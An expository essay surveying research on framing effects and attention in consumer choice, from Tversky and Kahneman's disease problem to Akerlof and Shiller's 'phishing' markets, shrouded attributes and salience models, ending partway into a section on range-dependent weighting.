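# Attention Manipulation and Framing: How Shifting Focus Changes Choices When the Facts Stay the Same

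## Changing a choice without changing the facts

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same situation lead people to different judgments or choices. It is the best-studied case of a broader effect, in which drawing people's attention to different features of an option can change their choice without telling them anything new about it. Shop labels, medical advice, political slogans and booking websites all offer examples.

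*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the most famous demonstration. Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia were asked to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. For one group of 152, programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose A, the certain option. Another 155 students read the same story with the results stated as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die; under programme D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, the certain option. A and C are the same programme, as are B and D, so the change of wording cut the share choosing certainty by 50 percentage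 points. The students were answering a classroom questionnaire about a hypothetical disease, but Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation is prospect theory, an account of how people judge risky options. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, while "die" sets it at zero. A square root can stand in for the theory's curve to show how this reverses the choice, although this is a simplification and ignores how the theory treats probabilities. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the certain option is more attractive. Counted as losses, 400 certain deaths come to −20 and the gamble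 comes to two thirds of −24.5, or about −16.3, so the gamble is more attractive.

The disease problem shows inconsistency but not necessarily a bad choice, because nobody can say which programme is right. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows that framing can lead people to choose a clearly worse option. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. Most (84%) chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and most (87%) chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, those two choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either event. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to another 86 people, all 86 chose the better pair.

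Tversky and Kahneman also found a reversal in a game with cash prizes, which one in ten participants would actually play. The game had a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who got past that stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose between these before the game began. In this version, 74% chose the $30. The overall odds are the same as in a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, but only 42% of the people who saw the choice in that form chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people ignore the first stage because it is the same whichever option they pick, and so treat the $30 as certain.

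Framing also affects simpler judgments. Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, had consumers rate ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". They rated the "lean" beef higher. An earlier experiment cited in the paper found that people also thought a purchase more likely when they read the percentage of lean meat rather than fat. The 1988 study added a tasting, and the label made less difference once people had eaten the meat. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which a judgment is a weighted average of the evidence a person has. If the label and a general impression of beef each have a weight of 1, the label makes up half of the judgment. If tasting the beef then adds evidence with a weight of 2, the label's share drops to a quarter, although its weight is still 1.

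### Kinds of frame

Fat content is an attribute of beef, meaning a feature that bears on its value. Equivalence framing describes one attribute in two logically equivalent ways, such as "75% lean" and "25% fat". Much of what people call framing in politics is emphasis framing, which stresses some true considerations over others. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dispute over whether companies may turn away same-sex couples, which one camp presents as a matter of equal service and the other as a matter of religious liberty. Both considerations may be real, but neither implies the other. Emphasis framing is probably more common outside the laboratory, and it is harder to study because two messages that differ in content may well teach people different things.

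By the 1990s the experimental results looked contradictory. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) blamed this on researchers using the word "framing" for several different operations, and sorted the studies by what the wording acts on. The usual results in the table come from Sher and McKenzie's reference entry *Framing Effects*.

| Type of frame | What the wording changes | Example | Usual result |
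|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | One feature of one object, stated as a good share or a bad share | Beef as "75% lean" or "25% fat" | People rate the object higher under the good wording |
| Risky-choice | The outcomes of a sure option and a gamble, stated as gains or as losses | The disease problem | More people take the sure option when they read about gains |
| Goal | The case for an action, stated as benefits of acting or costs of not acting | An appeal to wear seatbelts | More people act when they read about the costs of not acting |

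Sorting these effects matters because the beef and disease examples need different explanations. Calling beef "lean" makes it sound good, and people rate it higher. In the disease problem, the positive wording describes both programmes, so it cannot simply make one sound better than the other. Instead, it changes people's willingness to take a risk. A theory that explains one effect may not explain the other.

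Both effects still violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Theories of rational choice tend to take this principle for granted. Tversky and Kahneman compare it to looking at two neighbouring mountains: which one looks taller should not depend on where the viewer stands. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) treats invariance as a criterion of rational choice. In 1986, the two concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate", meaning that no single theory can capture both how people ought to choose and how they actually choose.

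McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) quote that conclusion and dispute it in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. They argue that invariance depends on two assumptions. The first is that both wordings give the listener the same information relevant to the choice. This can be false even for logically equivalent wordings if speakers choose their words for a reason. The second is that a rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that she either prefers one of any two options or finds them exactly equal. But someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having a more precise figure in mind, and she can be rational without one. Likewise, a person's values may not rank saving 200 people for certain against a one-in-three chance of saving 600. If she chooses a different programme under each wording, neither choice is an error. This is a fair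 defence of the students in the disease problem, but a much weaker one of the people who made the paired bets, because preferring $250 to $240 doesn't require precise values.

### Attention as a weight

Saying that a label "draws attention" to fat can mean that people look at the word, or that fat counts for more in their decision. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, uses "attention" in the second sense. In this sense, a pedestrian who adjusts her stride to uneven pavement is attending to the unevenness even if she never consciously thinks about it. A shopper can also stare at a price without giving it any weight. The attention weight of an attribute is how much it counts in a choice, compared with how much it would count if the decision-maker (the person or AI model choosing) considered it fully. Salience, the degree to which an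 attribute stands out, is one of the things that can raise this weight.

Conlon puts the idea in a formula. The value that a decision-maker perceives in an option is a sum over its attributes:

perceived value = Σ v · [θ · belief + (1 − θ) · default]

For each attribute, v is its importance to her, and the belief is the level she thinks it has. The less she attends to the attribute, the more she falls back on the default instead of her belief. The attention weight θ runs from 0, where the default replaces her belief entirely, to 1, where her belief counts in full.

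A buyer is choosing between two laptops. We score each attribute in points so that every v equals 1, and she knows all the scores.

| | Battery | Price | Value at full attention | Value with battery attention halved, default zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop A | +60 | −40 | 20 | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Laptop B | +30 | −15 | 15 | 15 − 15 = 0 |

With full attention, she prefers A, which scores 20 to B's 15. If something halves her attention to the battery, she prefers B, which scores 0 to A's −10. She has not changed her mind about any fact or about what she wants from a laptop. A smaller lapse would also change her choice. A's lead over B is 30θ − 25, where θ is the attention she gives the battery and 1 is full attention, so she prefers B whenever θ is below about 0.83.

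The default has a less obvious effect. Suppose that when she neglects the battery, she assumes an average one, worth 45 points, instead of leaving it out. At half attention, A is then worth 12.5 points and B 22.5. B still wins by 10 points because the same default is added to both laptops. But the default affects whether she buys anything, since both laptops are now worth more to her than keeping her money, and neither was with a default of zero. Conlon's experiment supports a default of zero. Pointing people to a desirable attribute made them more likely to choose the option that had it, even when the attribute was picked at random. If people had been assuming an average value, the reminder should have made no difference on average.

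The trouble with θ is that nobody can read it off a purchase. Conlon shows that when two attributes, k and j, each change by one unit, the ratio of the responses in demand is a product of three things:

response to k ÷ response to j = (ratio of importance) × (ratio of change in belief) × (ratio of attention)

If buyers react half as strongly to battery life as to price, they may care half as much about it, have heard about only half of the change, or give it only half the weight when choosing. The sales figures would be the same in each case. Conlon avoids this ambiguity by designing options whose attributes all convert into cash, which fixes how much each one matters, and by checking that participants know the conversion rates.

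Most studies have no such controls. Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997), in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, gave people chocolate to taste in a realistic package that described it as "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". The wording affected only the women, and the researchers say fat content was particularly salient to them. The women could have noticed the fat figure more, but the result would also fit if they simply cared more about fat, which is a difference in v and not in θ.

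The formula also fits some framing effects better than others. The label "25% fat" plausibly shifts weight from the lean part of the beef to the fatty part. The disease problem fits less well because prospect theory attributes the result to the reference point, which the formula doesn't include. This classic result may not be about attention at all.

### Where emphasis shades into omission

In terms of the formula, a seller who lies changes the buyer's belief to a false one. A seller who supplies a new fact also changes her belief, usually for the better, and one who withholds a fact leaves her with a mistaken belief or none. Directing attention means changing θ without changing her beliefs. The term is neutral and applies both to a doctor who reminds a patient of a side effect and to a salesman who keeps bringing the conversation back to the sound system.

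Real messages usually both inform people and direct their attention, because stating a fact also draws attention to it. Conlon showed participants messages such as "Remember, 12 pennies add $0.12!" after telling them that the topic of each message was random. Most participants already knew what the coins were worth, but the messages still changed their choices. When a message does contain new information, both effects occur together, and someone who sees only the resulting choice may attribute the whole change to the information.

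Framing is hardest to distinguish from omission. Flusberg and colleagues observe that anyone who speaks has to choose what to leave unsaid, so an omission alone doesn't show that a message is withholding information. Even the disease problem involves an omission. "200 people will be saved" gives half of the sure programme's result and leaves the reader to work out the 400 deaths, whereas the description of the gamble covers both its good and its bad outcome. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports a test of how much this matters. The researchers wrote nine descriptions for the gain version and nine for the loss version, and tried all 81 pairings on samples of 906 and 521 people. The usual pattern could grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether a description gave the good half, the bad half or both. A considerable framing effect remained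 across the balanced set. So part of the textbook result, though not all of it, comes from leaving out half of an outcome, even though any reader could work out the missing half by subtraction.

Outside the laboratory, the missing half may be harder to find. A hotel, for example, may mention a compulsory fee only on the last page of a booking. Economists call such a fee a shrouded attribute, meaning a cost or feature that buyers could discover but that the seller keeps out of view. A guest who never reads that far has a false belief about the price. A guest who has paid the fee before and forgets it while comparing rooms has a true belief but gives it little attention (a low θ). Both may book the same room, and neither the hotel nor a regulator could tell that their reasons differed. Stating the fee up front on a page that all guests see would inform some of them and only remind others.

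### Four views

There are four competing views of these facts. One is that markets reward sellers who exploit misplaced attention, so competition alone won't stop them. A psychological view is that attention determines how much each attribute counts, so anything that makes an attribute stand out can change a choice. McKenzie, Sher and others argue instead that a frame carries information, and that listeners are often right to respond to it. Sceptics say that the effects are small and fragile, and that a few striking demonstrations have inflated their reputation.

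These views can overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If framing changes choices by shifting attention, redirecting attention should affect even people who already know every relevant fact. If framing works by conveying information, its effect should disappear once the listener can learn nothing from the wording. The sceptics' case depends on how large the effects are in shops, on screens and in conversations with chatbots. Testing these views would not settle when directing someone's attention wrongs them, which depends partly on what the person directing it intended and on how easily the other person could have looked elsewhere.

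## The view that markets reward sellers who misdirect attention

In *Phishing for Phools*, Akerlof and Shiller (2015) argue that competition pushes sellers to exploit people's weaknesses, including misplaced attention. Both are Nobel laureates in economics, and they write as admirers of free markets. Akerlof told the IMF (2015) that the book grew out of conversations with Daniel Kahneman some 25 years earlier. Kahneman had remarked that psychologists look for the errors people make, while economists think in terms of equilibrium, in which any profit one person passes up will be taken by someone else. Akerlof and Shiller combine the two ideas, arguing that if people keep making errors that sellers could profit from, a seller will eventually exploit them.

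### Phishing and phools

Akerlof and Shiller use "phish" to mean getting someone to do something that serves the phisherman's interests but not the target's. They take the word from internet fraud but apply it to legal conduct too, and a phisherman does not have to lie. A "phool" is anyone who is phished, for whatever reason.

Informational phools act on information that someone designed to mislead them. Shareholders in the energy company Enron, for example, relied on accounts that booked an investment's expected future profits as soon as the company made the investment. Psychological phools may know all the relevant facts. Some misread them because of a cognitive bias, which Akerlof and Shiller liken to an optical illusion, and others let their emotions overrule their common sense. Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk in Las Vegas, for example, knows she will lose at the slot machines but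 plays until her money is gone.

Only some of this concerns attention. An Enron shareholder could have studied the profit figures closely and still formed a false belief. Mollie's beliefs are true, and her problem looks more like compulsion than overlooking a fact. Attention matters most for a buyer who knows about a cost but gives it too little weight when she chooses.

Phools all choose something other than what would be good for them. Akerlof and Shiller say such a person has two sets of tastes, those that would make her life better and the "monkey-on-the-shoulder tastes" that she acts on. They ask the reader to imagine capuchin monkeys with money to spend in human shops. Researchers have already taught capuchins to trade with money, and capuchins love fruit snacks filled with marshmallow. Businesses would soon supply whatever the monkeys would pay for, and Akerlof and Shiller expect the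 monkeys would end up malnourished, exhausted and ill.

Akerlof and Shiller accept the well-known theorem that a competitive market, setting aside problems such as pollution, reaches a state in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. They disagree with standard economics about how reassuring this is, because the market efficiently satisfies the tastes people act on, even if those are the monkey's tastes.

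### Why free entry leads to phishing

Akerlof and Shiller explain equilibrium with supermarket queues, which are usually about the same length because each new shopper joins the shortest one. Businesses similarly invest where profits are unusually high, until those profits become ordinary. A weakness that nobody has yet exploited offers unusual profit, like an empty checkout offers a shorter wait. In a phishing equilibrium, businesses have already taken every such opportunity.

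Akerlof and Shiller's favourite example is Cinnabon, which Rich and Greg Komen, a father and son from Seattle, founded in 1985. The Komens promoted an 880-calorie frosted roll as the world's best cinnamon roll. They put their bakeries in airports and shopping malls, where people with a little time to spare would smell the baking. Customers could find out the calorie count, but not easily. The chain grew to more than 750 bakeries in over 30 countries. Akerlof and Shiller argue that "the free-market system exploits our weaknesses automatically", so if the Komens had not done this, someone else would eventually have had a similar idea.

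Markets can reward misdirection without any ill will. Suppose an airport has one unit to let, and that a cinnamon-roll stall there would earn $900 a day before rent, while a salad bar would earn $600. The salad seller can't pay more than $600 a day in rent without losing money, so the roll seller outbids her. If a second roll seller then wants the unit, the two bid the rent up towards $900, and the winner makes no more than an ordinary living. The salad seller loses the unit if she keeps to her principles, even though the airport has just taken the best offer and the roll seller has sold people something they like.

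A seller also does not have to understand the weakness to exploit it. Hernandez (2016), in *Are you being taken for a phool?*, describes how advertisers print different redemption codes on two versions of an advertisement, count how many customers use each code and drop the version that does worse. A firm that repeats this test often enough will find its customers' weak spots even if nobody there is looking for them.

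Akerlof and Shiller go further, saying that managers who refuse to phish tend to lose their jobs to less scrupulous ones, and that even firms run by people of integrity usually have to phish to survive. The Cinnabon argument doesn't establish this, because it implies only that someone will sell the rolls. A reviewer in Prospect complains that the book does not explore how far firms might succeed by behaving better. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in The New York Review of Books, suggests that markets may divide, with sophisticated customers avoiding sellers who phish and many others buying from them.

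The figures in Akerlof and Shiller's airport example would be the same if travellers had thought carefully and wanted a cinnamon roll. Free entry explains why the market supplies whatever people will pay for, but it can't show that they are paying because of a weakness.

### The wrong focus

Akerlof and Shiller attribute phishing in general to the "manipulation of focus". In each of their cases, the target is concentrating on the wrong thing. Sometimes the seller diverts the target's attention, as a magician or a pickpocket does, and sometimes only has to find people whose attention is already elsewhere.

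Most people watch their spending most of the time, but Akerlof and Shiller point out that a few lapses can undo months of care, and that businesses know when lapses are likely. Weddings and funerals are two such times. A couple planning a wedding are thinking about the day rather than the budget, and they read in bridal magazines that the "average wedding" costs nearly half of annual national income per person. House buyers similarly face a string of charges at closing, when most have already settled on a house.

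Supermarkets create the distraction themselves by putting eggs and milk, the most common purchases, at the back. Customers then walk past everything else and, in the words of Akerlof and Shiller, are "reminded of the other needs that you might have forgotten". Like Conlon's reminders about the value of coins, the layout works almost entirely by directing attention, since regular customers already know that the shop sells biscuits. It helps a shopper who remembers that she is out of soap, but it may also lead another to buy sweets she had resolved to give up. Whether the layout is a phish therefore depends on what people buy because of it.

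Most of the book's cases are less pure. One concerns Richard Cialdini, whose brother Robert is a psychologist known for his work on persuasion. Richard paid his way through college by buying two or three used cars a week through newspaper advertisements, cleaning them and advertising them again. He deliberately gave interested buyers overlapping appointments, so that whatever the car's merits, each buyer began to worry that someone else would get it.

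That trick probably worked in three ways. It shifted the buyer's attention from the car's condition to the risk of losing the car. It also truthfully told her that somebody else was interested, which is a sensible reason to think the price is fair. And it may have led her to overestimate demand, because buyers who happen to arrive together suggest stronger demand than buyers the seller has booked together. If she paid too much, nobody could tell from the sale which of the three was responsible.

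Credit cards are a bigger case, and the harm they do also has several causes. Akerlof and Shiller argue that people spend far more with cards than with cash, and that many then pay heavily in late fees and interest. Card interest stood at almost 12% when they wrote, so someone who carried a balance of $2,000 for a year paid about $240. They describe how the financial adviser Suze Orman asks new clients to add up what they spend, and the total almost always falls short of what their records show. Those clients have a false belief about their own spending, even though they had the means to correct it. A customer who never read the terms is missing information about the late fee. One who knows the due date but forgets it has a lapse of attention, and a reminder would help only this kind of customer. One who thinks clearly about the bill but cares much more about today than about next month has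 what economists call present bias.

Some of the book's most serious cases have little to do with attention. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale from 1999 to 2004, and Akerlof and Shiller cite estimates that it caused between 26,000 and 56,000 cardiovascular deaths in the United States. Patients who didn't know of the risk could not have protected themselves by focusing more on what they did know.

### Why a rival gains nothing by telling the truth

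Credit card companies earn interest and late fees from customers who slip up, while those who pay in full each month avoid both. A rival that advertises this and offers a more honest card may not win customers, for reasons Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). Their model covers products with a visible price and an expensive extra that buyers may overlook, such as a printer and its ink.

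This example uses invented figures to illustrate the model's logic. A printer costs $100 to make, and the ink it uses over its life costs $20 to make. Sellers charge $100 for the ink, making $80 on every customer who buys it. Half of all customers are naive and compare only printer prices. The other half are informed and avoid the expensive ink by refilling their cartridges, which costs them $40 in money and trouble.

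Since half of the customers buy the ink, a seller makes an average profit of $40 on ink for each printer it sells. Sellers compete for that $40 by cutting the price of the printer to $60, at which point they only break even. Now a rival enters the market and sells both the printer and the ink at cost.

| Customer and seller | Printer | Ink or refills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive customer, existing seller | $60 | $100 | $160 |
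| Informed customer, existing seller | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Any customer, honest rival | $100 | $20 | $120 |

The naive customers would save $40 by switching to the rival, but they compare only the printer prices, and the rival's printer costs $40 more. So the rival advertises the true cost of the ink. A naive customer who understands the advertisement becomes an informed one. She now knows that buying from the rival would cost her $120, but also that she can buy the $60 printer, refill the cartridges and pay only $100 in total. So she stays with the existing seller, which now loses $40 on her instead of making $40. The rival paid for the advertisement but gets none of this money. To win her over, it would have to charge less than $100 in total and lose more than $20 on each sale.

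A firm that corrects customers' mistakes teaches them to take advantage of its competitors' low prices, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing." Nobody in the market has to be unusually greedy, and sellers earn no more than ordinary profits. Each naive customer pays $40 above cost, which makes the printer $40 cheaper for an informed customer. She ends up only $20 better off than if she had bought everything at cost, because refilling costs her $20 more than ink sold at cost would. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic analysis of Akerlof and Shiller's equilibrium, also finds that phishing may benefit some consumers.

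The curse doesn't arise in every market. If only a fifth of customers were naive, the average profit on ink would be $16 and printers would sell for $84. An informed customer would then pay $124 with the existing sellers, so the honest rival's $120 would be the better offer. In this example, the rival can attract informed customers once fewer than a quarter of all customers are naive. It can also attract them if avoiding the extra is expensive. If refills cost $70 and half of the customers were naive, an informed customer would pay $130 with the existing sellers and would switch.

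In Conlon's terms, a naive customer behaves as if her attention weight on the price of ink were zero and her default were that ink is free. She may never have learned the price, or she may know it but not think of it in the shop. The model works the same way in either case, so it supports Akerlof and Shiller's claim about markets but doesn't show that sellers exploit inattention rather than ignorance.

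### Reputation and competition

Economists' standard reply to worries about trickery is that firms that deceive their customers don't last. David Gordon relies on it in *Economists for the Nanny State* (2016), a hostile review of the book in The Austrian, a magazine of the free-market Mises Institute. A golf instructor who promises to take twenty strokes off everyone's game may lose his customers when their scores don't improve. Gordon argues that because exposure is always possible, phishing is never a true equilibrium. He thinks the mere existence of protections defeats the proof, however well or badly they work.

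This requires too much of an equilibrium, which can exist despite forces pushing against it as long as nobody would gain by acting differently. In the printer market, anyone can expose the price of ink, but no seller profits by doing so. Gordon's point is a good one about golf lessons, where customers discover the failure themselves and have no easy way to benefit from it.

Akerlof and Shiller concede part of this. They devote a chapter to people and institutions that resist phishing, including product testers such as *Consumer Reports* and the Better Business Bureaus, which collect complaints. They write that when buyers can measure a product's quality, "for the most part, we get what we expect". But they think these protections do much less against psychological phishing, because no rating agency will stop someone who has an urge to break her diet. Complaints are also less useful when attention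 is misplaced, because someone who never notices that she overpaid won't complain.

Firms can also exploit a good reputation. Akerlof and Shiller argue that this happened before the financial crisis of 2008. Investors had long trusted bond-rating agencies, with good reason. Then investment banks began to pay the agencies for their ratings, and the securities became too complex for investors to check. Investors kept trusting the ratings because they had been reliable before. This was a failure of information more than of attention, but it shows that an honest record does not guarantee that a firm will stay honest.

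But the book also contains evidence that phishing can decline. In the 1890s, nearly every saloon in American cities had slot machines, until regulators banned or restricted them. The share of Americans who smoke has fallen by more than half, which Akerlof and Shiller attribute to social disapproval. Their claim is about markets without such restraints, and it describes markets that have them less well.

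### Whether people want what they buy

Akerlof and Shiller expect readers to ask what entitles them to judge other people's choices. They answer that people make decisions that "NO ONE COULD POSSIBLY WANT", and they give examples from personal finance, the wider economy, health and government. Nobody, they argue, wants to be obese or to lie awake worrying about bills.

Gordon replies that this doesn't follow, because smokers who don't want lung cancer may still want cigarettes enough to accept the risk. As he reads them, Akerlof and Shiller treat a choice as genuine only if the person likes all of its foreseeable consequences. Hardly any choice would pass that test, since even buying bread means giving up money the buyer would like to keep. He adds that they can't say instead that people simply choose unwisely, because if people are following their real preferences, however foolish, trickery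 isn't needed to explain their choices.

Akerlof and Shiller's best answer is that many people would reject these choices by their own standards. Mollie goes to Gamblers Anonymous, so she herself wants to stop. Gym membership is another strong case. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied more than 7,500 members of gyms around Boston, most of whom chose a monthly contract. Of those who did, 80% would have paid less by the visit. The mistake cost them about $600 a year out of average payments of $1,400. Nobody has to guess what these members wanted, because they could have had the same exercise for less money. Some may have chosen the contract to push themselves to go, but that is unlikely to explain why so many overpaid by so much. Akerlof and Shiller say that the members were too optimistic about how often they would go, which is a false belief and not a lapse of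 attention. The gyms also made it awkward to leave. All 83 that offered automatic renewal let members cancel in person, but only seven let them cancel by phone.

Cinnamon rolls are a weaker case, because a traveller can know that a roll is unhealthy, think about it and still want one. Sunstein, playing on Cinnabon's motto, writes that "Life does need frosting". Gordon's strongest objection concerns cigarettes. Akerlof and Shiller write that the easy availability of tobacco, "in and of itself, is the basic phish of the smokers". If merely offering something for sale counts as phishing, a seller can phish without misdirecting anyone, and Akerlof and Shiller's account of focus no longer covers their own examples.

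### Cases as evidence

*Phishing for Phools* is mostly a collection of stories, and several reviewers doubt that they prove much. Thornton, in a review essay also titled *Phishing for Phools*, complains of a "selective construction of events". Tabarrok notes that the advertising chapter opens with very old campaigns, and that Akerlof and Shiller criticise drug regulation without mentioning its trade-offs.

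Akerlof and Shiller's broader statistics have other possible explanations. In a survey they cite, almost half of American respondents said that they could not, or probably could not, raise $2,000 within a month. They attribute this to constant temptation, but low pay or medical bills could have the same effect. They also cite John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that living standards would rise eightfold in a century and that people would work 15 hours a week. By 2010, American incomes had risen 5.6-fold, but the working week was nowhere near 15 hours. Akerlof and Shiller conclude that markets keep creating new wants, but people may also have decided that larger homes and better medicine were worth the extra hours.

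Sunstein accepts the central claim that the invisible hand causes phishing, but he objects that "phishing" covers too many different things to test. House buyers who can't understand their closing costs, addicted smokers and cardholders who neglect next month's bill make different mistakes and need different remedies. He would rather count inattentive, overconfident and present-biased people separately, and ask when companies can profit from each group.

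Gabaix and Laibson's model is already testable. If it is right, sellers should hide extras where many customers overlook them and informed customers can easily avoid them, and should advertise the full price where neither is true. Experiments with hidden fees can measure how many buyers overlook a cost, but testing the claim about competition also requires observing what happens to firms that disclose the cost clearly.

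## The view that attention sets the weight of each feature

Customers overlook the price of printer ink because sellers keep it out of view, but attention can also shift when nobody has hidden anything. A $10 difference between two bottles of wine looks large in a shop and small in a restaurant where every bottle costs at least $50, even if the restaurant didn't intend this. Several economists and psychologists treat such shifts as a normal part of how people value things. In their models, the weight people give a feature depends on the context of the choice, but they disagree about which contexts raise it.

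### What stands out

In salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer apply to shopping in *Salience and Consumer Choice* (2013), an attribute stands out when it is far from the average of the options under comparison. One formula they use to measure this is:

salience = |level − average| ÷ (level + average)

The formula combines two ideas about perception. A price becomes more salient as it moves away from the average price. It becomes less salient when all prices rise by the same amount, because people notice a given difference less when the numbers are large.

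For each option, the buyer gives full weight to the more salient attribute and multiplies the other by a discount between 0 and 1. Bordalo and colleagues also rescale the weights to keep their sum constant, which doesn't affect the choices below. In their main example, a French wine is worth $30 to the buyer and an Australian wine is worth $20. The shop charges $20 for the French wine and $10 for the Australian, while the restaurant charges $60 and $50. The table uses a discount of 0.7, chosen for illustration.

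| | Quality | Price | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, French | 30 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.7 × 30 − 20 = 1 |
| Shop, Australian | 20 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4 |
| Restaurant, French | 30 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 30 − 0.7 × 60 = −12 |
| Restaurant, Australian | 20 | 50 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 20 − 0.7 × 50 = −15 |

The French wine costs $10 more in both places and is worth $10 more to her, so a buyer who weighed quality and price equally would be indifferent. In the shop, price stands out, so she buys the Australian wine. In the restaurant, $10 is small compared with an average price of $55, so quality stands out and she orders the French one.

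Both restaurant values are negative, however, so the diner would choose water if she could. Bordalo and colleagues leave out the option of buying nothing, and their result depends on that omission. When two wines are equally good deals in dollars, quality stands out only if both cost more than they are worth to her. If having wine with dinner made each bottle worth $60 more, price would stand out again and she would order the Australian.

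Salience can still make her splurge even when she is free to buy nothing. Suppose the restaurant adds only $20 to the shop prices, and count "no wine" as a third option with zero quality and zero price. The French wine's quality now stands out, so its perceived value is 30 − 0.7 × 40 = 2, and she pays $40 for a bottle that is worth $30 to her.

Adding an option can also change her choice between wines that are both worth buying. Bordalo and colleagues add a third wine to the shop, worth $30 and priced at $30. Nobody should want it, since the French wine is just as good and costs $10 less. But it raises the average price to $20, the price of the French wine, so that wine's price no longer stands out. Its quality now stands out instead, which raises its perceived value from 1 to 30 − 0.7 × 20 = 16. The Australian wine's value stays at 4, so she now prefers the French wine. Marketing researchers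 call the third wine a decoy. The theory implies that decoys with a poor ratio of quality to price help expensive, high-quality products but not cheap ones, and Bordalo and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of decoy studies that found this asymmetry.

They apply the theory to several older puzzles. The statistician Leonard Savage observed in 1954 that a buyer might prefer a $17,500 car with a radio to a $17,000 car without one, but refuse to pay $500 for the radio after agreeing to buy the car. The radio's price stands out much more on its own than as part of the price of a car.

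When petrol prices rise, many drivers switch to a cheaper grade, although the restaurant example suggests that they should care less about the price difference between grades. Bordalo and colleagues account for this by including expected prices in the average. A diner expects restaurant prices, so they don't surprise her, but a sudden rise at the pump makes price stand out. This is plausible, and the theory then clearly predicts that buyers should be insensitive to price differences when prices are high but expected, and very sensitive after an unexpected rise. But someone who doesn't know what buyers expected can use the theory to explain a shift in either direction after the fact.

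### Wide ranges and narrow ones

Two other models tie the weight of an attribute to its range, meaning the gap between the best and worst values on offer. Both use the same formula:

perceived value = Σ (weight for the attribute's range) × (value of the attribute)

In focusing theory, people give a feature more weight when the options differ more on it. Kőszegi and Szeidl (2013), in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, give the example of someone deciding whether to live in California or the Midwest. The climates differ a lot, but the two places are similar in most other things that make people happy, so she concentrates on the weather and overestimates how much better life in California would be. Once she is there, she rarely thinks about Midwestern winters. Kőszegi and Szeidl therefore assume that focus changes what people choose but not how much they enjoy it, so it can lead them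 to choose badly by their own standards.

Their theory implies a bias towards options whose advantages are concentrated in one attribute. Suppose that a workout takes 10 points of effort today and brings 1 point of better health on each of the next 15 days. The workout is worth doing, because the benefits total 15 points. Kőszegi and Szeidl treat each day as a separate attribute, so today has a range of 10 and each later day has a range of 1. If the weight simply equals the range, the effort counts as 10 × 10 = 100 and the benefits as 15 × 1 × 1 = 15, so the person skips the workout. If the person instead considers a year of daily workouts, the benefits of earlier sessions add up to 15 points on a typical day, which is more than that day's effort, so the plan looks attractive even though each single workout does not.

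Many economists explain such behaviour by present bias. In focusing theory, it happens because the costs come all at once while the benefits are spread out. The bias can therefore reverse when many small sacrifices lead to one big reward, such as finishing a marathon, and people may commit to too much work.

In *A Model of Relative Thinking*, Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019) reverse the effect of range. They assume that a wider range lowers an attribute's weight, because any given difference looks smaller beside a bigger one. A $5,000 difference in salary matters more to someone whose job offers run from $108,000 to $113,000 than to someone whose offers run from $68,000 to $153,000. They also assume that the weight falls more slowly than the range grows, so people still care more about the full difference across a wide range than across a narrow one.

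In one of their experiments, people were asked to imagine shopping for a phone. Some were to suppose that they had expected to pay between $490 and $510 and to spend between 5 and 55 minutes in the store. Others were to suppose that they had expected to pay between $190 and $810 and to spend between 15 and 45 minutes. All of them were then told that the phone cost $500 and that they had been there for 30 minutes, and were asked whether they would fill in a 15-minute survey to save $5. People who had expected a narrow range of prices and a wide range of times were more willing to, even though the saving and the time it took were the same for everyone.

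In all of these theories, the modeler has to decide what counts as an attribute. Kőszegi and Szeidl acknowledge the danger of choosing attributes to get a desired result, and suggest fixing them in advance for each kind of decision. They point out that even then an assistant professor may think of tenure as one achievement rather than as decades of separate benefits. Persuading her to see it one way or the other could change its weight without changing the facts, but the theory takes her way of seeing it as given.

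### Tests with an added option

Focusing and relative thinking make opposite predictions about an option that nobody wants. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested these predictions by varying the prices of two versions of each of 20 products, such as 300 or 100 chocolate truffles, 40 or 20 cups of Starbucks coffee, and a Bose or an AmazonBasics speaker. Participants first stated what each product was worth to them, and Somerville used their answers to set the prices. They then chose between the better version, the basic version and neither. Some participants won an $80 prize and had one of their choices carried out.

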